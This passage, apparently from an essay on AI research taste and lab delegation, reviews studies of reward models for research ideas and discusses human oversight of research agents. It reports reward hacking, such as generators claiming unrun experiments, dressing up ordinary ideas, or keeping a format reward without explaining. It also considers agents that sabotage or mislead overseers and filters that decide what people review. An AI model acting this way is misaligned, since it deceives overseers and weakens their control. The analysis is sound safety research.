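The judge may still have learned what attracts attention within a topic. In an example from Tong and colleagues, it correctly favours a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer while methods for producing data change quickly. This reasoning is sensible for predicting citations, but it depends more on the topic than on the quality of either paper. The judge's improvement on online attention also fits the view that it learned about popularity.

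The judge's task was also easier than choosing a project, because abstracts usually report what the researchers found, and someone choosing a project has to judge it before those findings exist.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator, which proposed follow-ups to highly cited papers from 2025. The judge compared every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A group of eight would require 28 comparisons, and an idea that beat six of the other seven would get a reward of 0.86.

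A panel of three leading models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. But when the team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the generator still won 73% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a model judge, whether or not it had learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows only that other models preferred them. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes a similar generator trained on predicted impact, and models judged its ideas too.

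### Learning one researcher's preferences

Citations average the views of thousands of people. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the taste of one person at a time. They took 400 research requests submitted to an online service and had five models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, which would take each of them about 67 hours at two minutes per idea. Three language models rated the same ideas on a more detailed scale.

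The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and tested how well it predicted the preferences of every other rater.

| Source of the reward model's training ratings | Accuracy for the first PhD researcher | Accuracy for the second PhD researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 77% | 80% |
| The other PhD researcher | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60% | 53% |
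| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% |

Each researcher's own reward model did best, but the other researcher's did nearly as well. The gap between people and language models was much larger, although part of it may be because only the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given the literature. The accuracy for a researcher's own reward model is probably a little overstated, because the team used the same test ideas to choose which version of each reward model to keep.

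Gu and colleagues then trained a small, 8-billion-parameter idea generator against each reward model. The two researchers compared its ideas with GPT-4.1's without knowing which were which. One preferred the generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce results at least this good about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. The language models also preferred the generator trained on their own ratings to those trained on other models' ratings. The two researchers did not make this comparison, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer a generator trained on their own taste to one trained on a colleague's.

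*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less of each researcher's time. The system scores a proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, depth and generality, then combines the scores using weights and rules meant to represent what the field as a whole values. After a researcher has made 15 comparisons, it adjusts the weights and adds personal rules.

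The system learns the general rules from hindsight. A "student" model judges old proposals using only information available at the time. A "teacher" model, which can see later results and citations, looks for the causes of the student's mistakes and rewrites its instructions. For example, if the student gave high novelty scores to proposals that merely claimed to be new, the teacher might tell it to require better evidence. The researchers reject any revision that reveals how a project turned out.

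They tested the system on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, each of whom judged ten further pairs. The system scored 69.3%, counting confident judgements more heavily. Other methods of learning from the same 15 comparisons scored between 42% and 64%, but the general rules alone scored 68.0%. Personal feedback therefore added about one correct answer across the 70 test pairs. When the team replaced its general rules with Tong and colleagues' citation judge and personalised that judge in the same way, the score fell to 64.4%.

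Personal taste made a difference in some cases. Two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the personal rules recovered more of these choices than changing the weights did. In a live trial, 20 researchers from several fields used two rankings, one based on their own taste and one by a model that only read their past choices. Where the rankings disagreed and the researchers showed more interest in one proposal than the other, they favoured the taste-based ranking's choice 68% of the time. Fan and colleagues measured interest by whether a researcher opened, refined or adopted a proposal, which doesn't establish that the proposal was good.

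A model of one person's taste will copy her habits along with her judgement. If she dislikes long projects, it will rarely suggest one, and she may not notice because the suggestions suit her. A lab could instead train separate models on researchers who disagree and take ideas from each. This would preserve some of the variety that a single model trained on their average view would lose.

### Learning from experimental results

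Experiments provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They removed the results from the descriptions, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict the better method, and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

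The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 51% for the same model without the training. The untrained model still did better than guessing, although the researchers say it did not. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same method in both orders, so random guessing would be right on only 25% of pairs.

They also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing and gave 45 of the pairs to groups of five. The majority view was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. This is encouraging, but a difference of seven pairs could be partly luck, and the best expert on each topic did nearly as well as the system. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. That is only slightly above the 69% that five people tossing coins would average, since each person's vote counts towards the majority.

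The researchers then tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. It was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, and adding the names of famous labs to the losing method did not mislead it. It had a slight bias towards longer descriptions. On 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines, taken from Si and colleagues' work on ideas by people and models, it was right 21 times, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve.

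Later work found that this skill transfers unevenly across fields. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 77% on language tasks, compared with 61% for GPT-5. On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Both did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but training gave a much smaller advantage than it had on language tasks. On the test pairs from the 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, the best version scored 67%.

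Wen and colleagues suggested using their predictor as a reward model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) cites later work that trains research agents this way, using predicted results instead of real ones. This would save a lot of computing time, but it would teach agents to favour ideas that look likely to succeed. An experiment that will almost certainly succeed rarely teaches anyone much. It would be better to use predictions as *TasteVal* (2026) suggests, to skip experiments with foreseeable results and spend the computing budget on uncertain ones.

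Even rewards based on real results favour ideas that are quick to test, as well as good ones. *REI* (2026) gives an example from recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Changing the formula a system minimises in training can raise its score at once. Modelling each user's several distinct interests may help less at first but lead to more improvements later. An idea generator trained on immediate scores will learn to produce more ideas of the first kind.

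*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained an idea generator on the results of real experiments. Longer reasoning tended to produce more complex ideas, which failed to run more often, so the generator learned to reason less. Near the end of training, 119 of 128 proposed ideas were versions of the same two. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which may describe the same runs, adds that the average reward rose but the best idea in each round did not reliably improve.

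Training can raise the average quality of a generator's ideas and still make it much less useful for research if it also makes their quality less varied. In research, one excellent idea is worth more than a hundred decent ones. Suppose the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of 100 ideas will typically be about 10. If training raises the average to 6 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, the best of 100 will be only about 7.3.

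### Over-optimising the reward model

Over-optimisation happens when training raises the score from a reward model without making the ideas better, much as agents gamed benchmark scores.

Gu and colleagues warn that a generator of research ideas might learn to describe ordinary ideas in polished language, repackage existing literature as something new, or claim that it has already finished an experiment. All three can earn high scores from a reward model trained on honest proposals. For example, people who write good proposals often write well, so the reward model may have learned to give good writing a high score.

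Suppose a reward model scores proposals accurately, except that it adds two points when a proposal includes a claim to have results. At first, only one proposal in 50 includes the claim, but these proposals score unusually well, so training makes them more common until every proposal includes it. The average score has then risen by almost two points, but the ideas are no better. Because training compares proposals within a group, the claim no longer gives any of them an advantage, but a proposal without it would be at a disadvantage.

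Gu and colleagues use two main defences. First, another model rewrites each idea in plain language before the reward model scores it, so polished wording doesn't raise the score. Second, a separate judge checks for invented evidence, lack of novelty, impractical plans, unimportant questions and parts that don't fit together. It scores each aspect from 0 to 4, and each missing point lowers the reward by 0.25. For example, an idea that gets 4.6 from the reward model but loses one point for invented evidence, two for novelty and one for coherence has a final reward of 3.6. Proposals also lose reward if they are too long or ignore the required format.

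To test these defences, the team removed one part of the system at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra, whose ratings had trained the taste reward model, compare each reduced version's ideas with the full system's. It picked the full system's ideas in 45 of 76 cases against the version without the rewriting, 51 of 76 against the one without the taste reward model, and 69 of 76 against the one without the quality judge. General quality checks therefore seem to have mattered more than the personal taste the project set out to learn. The quality judge is also a model, so further training could exploit its mistakes too.

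Reward models can exploit flaws in their own training as well. To get their predictor to explain its choices, Mule and colleagues gave it extra reward for using the right format. One version stopped writing explanations and still received the reward. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version often justified its choice on the grounds that an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

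The best check on over-optimisation is to judge new ideas by the same standard the reward model was trained on. If that standard is human ratings, a researcher can rate 30 ideas in an afternoon. If it is experimental results, running new experiments may take weeks, and if it is citations, they take years to accumulate.

### Whether learned taste carries over to alignment

Labs most need good taste on questions whose answers can't be checked soon, such as whether a project on today's models will matter for much more capable ones. Training directly on researchers' ratings has a weakness here, because researchers can prefer the wrong project. Bowkis and colleagues examine two other approaches.

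The first is to train on an easier task and hope the skill generalises. In their example, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the easier one is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learned to predict them might understand what makes models lie. Wen and colleagues' predictor is a step in this direction, and they compared it with experts on five topics, including alignment.

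The easier task is only as good as the tests it uses. If an honesty test mostly measures whether a model knows the facts, a model trained to predict the test's results will learn about knowledge rather than honesty. Also, if nobody can judge the real task, nobody can measure whether the skill carried over. Some people expect training on a growing number of checkable tasks to be enough, because models already write well even though good writing has no clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models probably learned to write well from direct feedback on similar tasks.

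The experiments on citations and leaderboards can't settle this. A judge trained on computer science got better at predicting citations in physics, but citations existed in both fields. Transfer from language tasks to other leaderboards was weak, even though those tasks are much more like one another than like judging how a future AI will behave, which is a reason for caution.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer on questions that only seem to lack answers. These could come from finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. Another option is to use tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, then see whether a method helps the non-experts reach the experts' answers. A lab could also adapt Fan and colleagues' hindsight training to alignment by collecting old research proposals, asking which of them proved useful, and training a model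 to recognise these from the proposals alone. But this would teach the model what was useful for past systems, and a project whose value depends on systems nobody has built yet might count as a failure.

The second route is scalable oversight, or helping people judge work too difficult for them to judge unaided. A lab could choose and train its reviewers more carefully, or have experts revise their opinions after seeing one another's reasons. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because human judgement still limits the result. More ambitious methods split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI agents argue for opposite answers until they reach a single disputed point on which the argument depends, and a person judges only that point.

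Splitting a research decision into smaller questions may still leave some that are hard to answer. A lab deciding whether to fund a lie detector might ask whether the method is new, whether the team can build it, whether it will work on more capable models, and whether the result would change any decision. The first two are fairly easy to check, but the third still requires a difficult judgement about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting helps if each smaller question is easier than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

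Someone also has to combine the answers. Suppose a project succeeds only if four conditions hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the project has a 41% chance of success. If they all depend on the same underlying fact, such as whether models represent lies in a consistent way, the chance could be as high as 80%. Existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to handle such correlations.

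A lab could combine the two routes by training on an easier task and using scalable oversight only to check whether the skill carried over. Bowkis and colleagues think this may take fewer resources. The check would need far fewer judgements than training, so reviewers could spend longer on each one, but the mistakes they share would still affect the check.

### Whether this also speeds up capabilities research

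A method that teaches a model to choose good safety projects might also teach it to choose good projects for making AI more powerful. One reader raised this worry about TASTE, Baig and colleagues' benchmark of preferences between safety proposals. The reader thought TASTE was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could use to improve its models.

One of the TASTE researchers replied that the benchmark differs by testing taste on safety questions and where no clear measure of success exists. He expects companies to train the kind of taste that can be checked quickly anyway. He also thought TASTE's dataset was too small to have much immediate effect. He expected its method of collecting better human judgements to matter more, and to help safety researchers more than capabilities researchers, who would probably work it out for themselves.

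He was uncertain whether training on TASTE would improve taste in safety research specifically or in hard-to-check research generally. If the improvement were general, it could also benefit capabilities research, which involves choices that are hard to check too. He also saw a risk in having many such benchmarks, because companies could use them to find training methods that generalise more widely.

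The reply is fairly convincing about TASTE itself. Data for predicting experimental results already come mostly from papers that try to raise benchmark scores, so 92 pairs of safety proposals would add little to the data a company can already use to improve capabilities. The researchers also share the dataset only on request. But they have published the method, which he expects to matter most.

The argument is weaker for a much larger programme of the same kind. If taste learned from safety proposals transfers poorly, it will do little to speed up capabilities research, but it may also fail on the alignment questions that matter most. It will probably help with both if it transfers well. Safety would gain more than capabilities research only if the skill transferred more easily between alignment questions than from alignment to capabilities. A lab could test this by training a model on safety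 proposals and comparing how much it improved on safety questions from a different area with how much it improved on ordinary machine-learning proposals.

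## Deciding what to hand over to models, and when

Companies already let models do much of their research, although nobody has shown that the models have good research taste. The companies say that people still make the most important decisions. Their figures broadly support this, but also suggest it could change quickly.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Agents carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

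The agents still need a lot of help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure doesn't show how much the help mattered, because correcting a file name and rescuing a hopeless plan could each count as one intervention. It also covers only tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could determine, which probably leaves out many of the fuzzier ones.

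OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. This fits the claim that people set the priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent's one-paragraph recommendation of an experiment could matter more than the 10,000 lines of code it then writes to run it.

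Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave comparable figures the same month. Its index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where a system would also identify the problem and decide what to do about it.

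Under these definitions, Claude could lead every project at Anthropic without having chosen any of them, because even at AL4 a person writes the high-level prompt and so usually chooses the problem. The rise to 26% is therefore good evidence that people are handing over larger tasks, but weak evidence that they are letting Claude set research priorities.

Anthropic built the index from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, so a decision two researchers made over lunch may not appear in it. Outsiders can't easily check the result, but Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these.

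METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, has since spent about 11 weeks examining the company's research by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It found that people remained in control and that most of the speed-up came from using models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

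METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's summary.

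A company's account of itself can be wrong in either direction. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR later compared Anthropic's public August risk report with private data and found that the report "overall understates" the acceleration.

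Self-reported productivity is especially hard to interpret. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the benchmark scores of the company's models were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025. Both figures could be accurate, because researchers can finish tasks much faster without speeding up discoveries by as much.

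### The pressure to hand over more

As agents get faster, the decisions that people keep take up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose agents take over 80% of the work and do it 12 times as fast as people did, while people do the other 20% at the old speed. The project then takes 20% + 80%/12, or about 27%, of the original time, and people's part accounts for three-quarters of that.

| Arrangement | Overall speed-up | Share of the time that people's part takes |
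|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 1 | 100% |
| Agents do 80% of the work, 12 times as fast | 3.8 | 75% |
| Agents do 80% of the work, 100 times as fast | 4.8 | 96% |
| Agents do 90% of the work, 12 times as fast | 5.7 | 57% |

Handing over half of the remaining human work saves more time than making the agents eight times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. A lab that wants to go faster will therefore focus on handing over whatever people still do, whether or not models are good at it. The Decoder mentions Amdahl's law in its summary of Anthropic's scenarios for the future and says that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

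A lab under this pressure may never explicitly decide to hand anything over. A lead might accept an agent's suggestion for the next experiment because she is busy, find that it worked, and accept the next ten suggestions without reading them as closely.

### Whether people can outsource work they can't judge

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks people generally can't outsource work they can't judge. In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), he recalls that Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the year a dairy farmer protected his wife and children by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid almost any price for the farmer's knowledge, but many healers claimed to offer protection, and he couldn't tell whose remedy worked. Wentworth applied similar reasoning to AI in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). Agents may not help a lab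 that doesn't understand alignment well enough to recognise a good answer, even if they produce a million answers.

People who can't operate still hire surgeons by relying on a surgeon's record and on other surgeons' opinion of her. Both are informative only because somebody eventually sees which patients recover. Wentworth's argument is therefore weak where an experiment will soon show whether a method works, as in most of the work that agents have done well so far. It is much stronger for problem selection, where evidence that a problem was well chosen may come years later or not at all.

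Leike's plan partly avoids the problem of relying on a model whose work people can't judge, because they would first hand over research to a model whose work they could still read. The problem arises at the next handover, when that model's successor does work that people can't follow and the lab has to rely on the first model's opinion of it.

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, would go further. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), he writes that his goal is to put himself out of a job. He wants developers to concentrate on building agents that can safely replace human researchers, and to leave the alignment of much more capable systems to those agents. The agents must do safety work at least as well as people would, and developers must have good reason to trust them. The agents don't have to be perfect, because human researchers working against a deadline would make mistakes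 too.

How much a lab should trust its agents before handing over a problem depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose agents would have an 80% chance of solving an alignment problem in time if they were trustworthy, and no chance if they weren't. If people working alone would have a 40% chance, handing over is the better bet once the lab is more than 50% confident that the agents are trustworthy. If people had several more years and so a 75% chance, the lab would need to be about 94% confident. Slower AI development would therefore justify a much stricter standard for delegation. The standard should be higher than these figures in either case, because untrustworthy agents might persuade the lab that it had solved a problem when it hadn't, which is worse than knowing that it has failed.

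Carlsmith also thinks the field should try to automate alignment research, since people may be too slow on their own. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes evaluating research by its output from evaluating it by the process that produced it. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. But when an agent recommends spending a year studying deception instead of jailbreaks, reading the recommendation may not be enough to judge it. The lab could also look at how it trained the agent and how well the agent's earlier recommendations turned out.

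This partly answers Wentworth, because a buyer who can't judge a remedy may still be able to judge how someone tested it. But someone has to decide whether the process is a good one and, if the earlier recommendations were about easier problems, how much they show about harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about undetected errors applies to both judgements. The four writers disagree less about a lab's next step than about a complete handover, since all of them could consistently support letting agents choose the training method in the sycophancy project.

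### Ability and authority

A lab needs to know whether people are keeping a decision because they make it better than models would or because they ought to be responsible for it.

If a lab leaves a decision to people because they make it better than models do, it should hand the decision over once tests show that a model does at least as well, and take it back if a later model does worse. A lead who insists on choosing approaches when agents would choose better ones is slowing down research that might prevent serious harm. Ability also varies by decision, so a model might take over the choice of training methods years before it could choose problems.

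Better models do not weaken the argument that humans should keep the decisions they have the authority to make. A patient decides whether to have an operation even though her surgeon knows far more about medicine. The surgeon may be able to tell her that her risk of dying is 5%, but his skill doesn't entitle him to decide whether the benefit is worth that risk to her.

Decisions about AI research involve similar choices about risk. Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called this figure conservative because work that helped safety and capabilities equally was counted as capabilities work. A very good model might be able to predict how much doubling the share would reduce the risk of an accident, but that prediction wouldn't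 settle how much risk the public should bear in return for faster progress.

A company's executives have no special right to settle this either, and OpenAI itself writes that whether and how to pursue AI that improves itself should depend partly on informed democratic choices. But societies can hold executives responsible. Boards can dismiss them, courts can fine them and legislatures can restrict what they do. A company can retrain or switch off a model, but that does little for anyone harmed by the model's decision.

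Models also have a potential conflict of interest when they decide how people should study models. Judges step aside from cases involving their relatives, even if they are honest and the most capable judges available. Similarly, a lab might have good reason not to let a model decide how much to spend on testing whether models like it are trustworthy, even if the model has always chosen well.

Keeping authority over models can make some decisions worse. Suppose a model picks the better of two projects 80% of the time and the research lead does so 70% of the time. If she overrules the model whenever they disagree, the lab gets the better project only 70% of the time. The lab does better if she overrules the model only for reasons that don't depend on her being the better forecaster, such as a project exposing the public to a risk the company had promised to avoid.

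Authority is a reason for people to keep some decisions, though perhaps fewer than researchers would like. If the sycophancy team is choosing between new dialogues and a repaired reward model, hardly anyone outside the lab has a stake in the choice, so it should probably go to whoever is better at it, person or model. Deployment is different because it exposes many people to risks they didn't choose. Problem selection falls between the two. It requires forecasts, such as whether anyone has a reasonable way to attack deception, but how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against harms that chatbots already cause is partly a question of values. A lab could let a model estimate how tractable and neglected each problem is while people decide how much weight to give each kind of harm.

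Signing off on a decision also doesn't by itself give a person authority over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A lead who approves research plans she has no time to read would be blamed if they went wrong, but her approval would not make them safer.

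### When human control becomes nominal

A person has only nominal control over a decision that an agent has in practice already made. This can happen because there is too much to read. In Chen and colleagues' study of ten failures, the agents made 1,601 attempts. A lead who spent 30 minutes on each would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, while the agents finished each run within 48 hours.

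She would probably ask an agent to pick the best 20, which she could read in ten hours. She would choose among those 20 herself, but the agent would already have rejected the other 1,581. If it undervalued a whole family of methods, she might never see any of them and would have no reason to notice they were missing. Its summaries could influence her too, for example by describing one method's risks at length and another's in half a sentence.

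Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents involves even more selection. About 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. Reading all the flagged transcripts at 30 minutes each would take 1,250 people working full-time. Filtering is sensible because most of the transcripts may well be harmless, but it leaves people in control only to the extent that the software picks the right cases for them to review.

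The same problem affects the hopeful scenario in which people keep control of the direction of research. The Decoder's summary describes companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000. In the smaller case, each person would be responsible for as much work as 100 people do now. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only reviewing would have 24 minutes for each worker's weekly output, or 2.4 minutes in the larger case.

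A lab should measure its oversight as well as its agents' output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for both, partly to find out whether oversight can keep pace as research speeds up. A team lead could record what share of proposals a person reads in full and how often human review changes a decision.

Approval rates alone are hard to interpret. If a lead approves 98% of her agents' proposals, either the proposals are excellent or she has stopped reading them. The lab could find out by occasionally planting a proposal with an obvious defect.

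She can also check the filter by reading a random sample of what it rejected. Reading forty rejected methods would take her 20 hours. If one rejected method in ten deserved a place on the shortlist, her sample would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand did, the chance would be about 4%. Random sampling would show her that an agent was dismissing many good ideas, but it would usually miss a single brilliant one.

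People could also set the selection rules before the agents start. For example, the lead could require the shortlist to include the best method from each of five families, which would protect her from an agent that favoured one family. She could also run fewer agents, because a hundred methods that somebody understands may be more useful to an alignment team than a thousand that nobody does, at least when the score isn't trustworthy.

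### Tests before each handover

Before handing a decision to a model because the model is good enough at it, a lab should compare the model with the people who make that decision now. Public benchmarks are a weak substitute for this comparison. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. Reproducing a finished paper is useful, but it doesn't require a model to decide whether the paper was worth writing.

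A lab can test how well a model chooses the next step in research by using finished projects that the model doesn't know. The past projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest for testing transfer would also work here, and the lab can add unpublished failures. For each project, it can reconstruct what the team knew at a particular decision point, remove everything that came later, and ask the model what to do next. Someone then compares the model's choice with the team's choice and with the result.

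The main difficulty is that a lab usually knows how only one option turned out. If the team chose to repair its reward model and failed, nobody knows whether the new dialogues would have worked. The lab can use decisions where the team tried both options, or run the missing experiment in some cases. It also needs many past decisions. If people and the model both choose correctly 70% of the time, the lab would need about 260 decisions to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the model is ten points worse. Few labs have that many finished alignment projects, but each project contains several decisions about approaches and follow-up experiments, so the test is more practical for those decisions than for problem selection.

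**Tasks that experts can judge and novices can't.** These tasks, also suggested by Bowkis and colleagues, let a lab rehearse a future in which models know more than its best researchers. The lab could ask people new to interpretability to choose between research plans with an agent's help, then have experienced interpretability researchers assess the choices. Suppose the novices choose well 55% of the time alone and 80% with the agent, while the experts reach 85%. The agent's advice has closed most of the gap. But if the novices also become much more confident in the bad plans they approve, the lab's own experts may one day be misled in the same way. The test can't show this with certainty, because experts may have blind spots that novices don't.

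A blind comparison of choices is the test closest to the actual decision being handed over. For a few months, the model and the research leads each choose from the same list of projects and record their reasons before seeing the other's choice. When they disagree, the lab funds both projects at a small scale. Researchers who don't know who chose which project then judge what the lab learned from each.

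Suppose the two sides disagree 30 times. If they were equally good, the model's project would win 20 or more of those comparisons only about 5% of the time, so 20 wins would be fairly good evidence that the model chooses better. The judges would need time to discuss the results, since the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed only about half the time before they talked. Some projects that look worthless after three months will turn out to matter after three years. The comparison can't correct for that, so it will favour whichever side picks more projects that produce quick results.

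Another problem with a trial lasting several months is that the lab may replace the model before the trial ends. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic went from almost nothing to a quarter in about six months. A lab could run the quick test on finished projects for every new model, and use the slow trial to find out whether good results on that test predict good choices. If they do, the lab won't have to repeat the slow trial for each model.

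Before it sees any results, the lab should write down what result would justify a handover, in terms specific enough for outsiders to apply. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after METR's assessment, saying the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. A lab might similarly decide that its model had passed a vague test of research taste when outsiders would say it had failed, particularly if the lab was in a hurry.

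All these tests measure competence, and a model that intended to sabotage the research could pass them.

Even after a model passes, a lab can limit the damage from a mistaken handover. It could start by letting the model allocate 5% of the computing budget, and increase the share only if those projects turn out at least as well as the others. People should also keep making some decisions, perhaps one in ten, so that the lab can compare the model's choices with theirs and still has people able to take over again.

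Keeping that ability may require more than reserving a few decisions for people. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, which it probably was. But junior researchers may also have lost a chance to learn how experienced colleagues think about a failed experiment.
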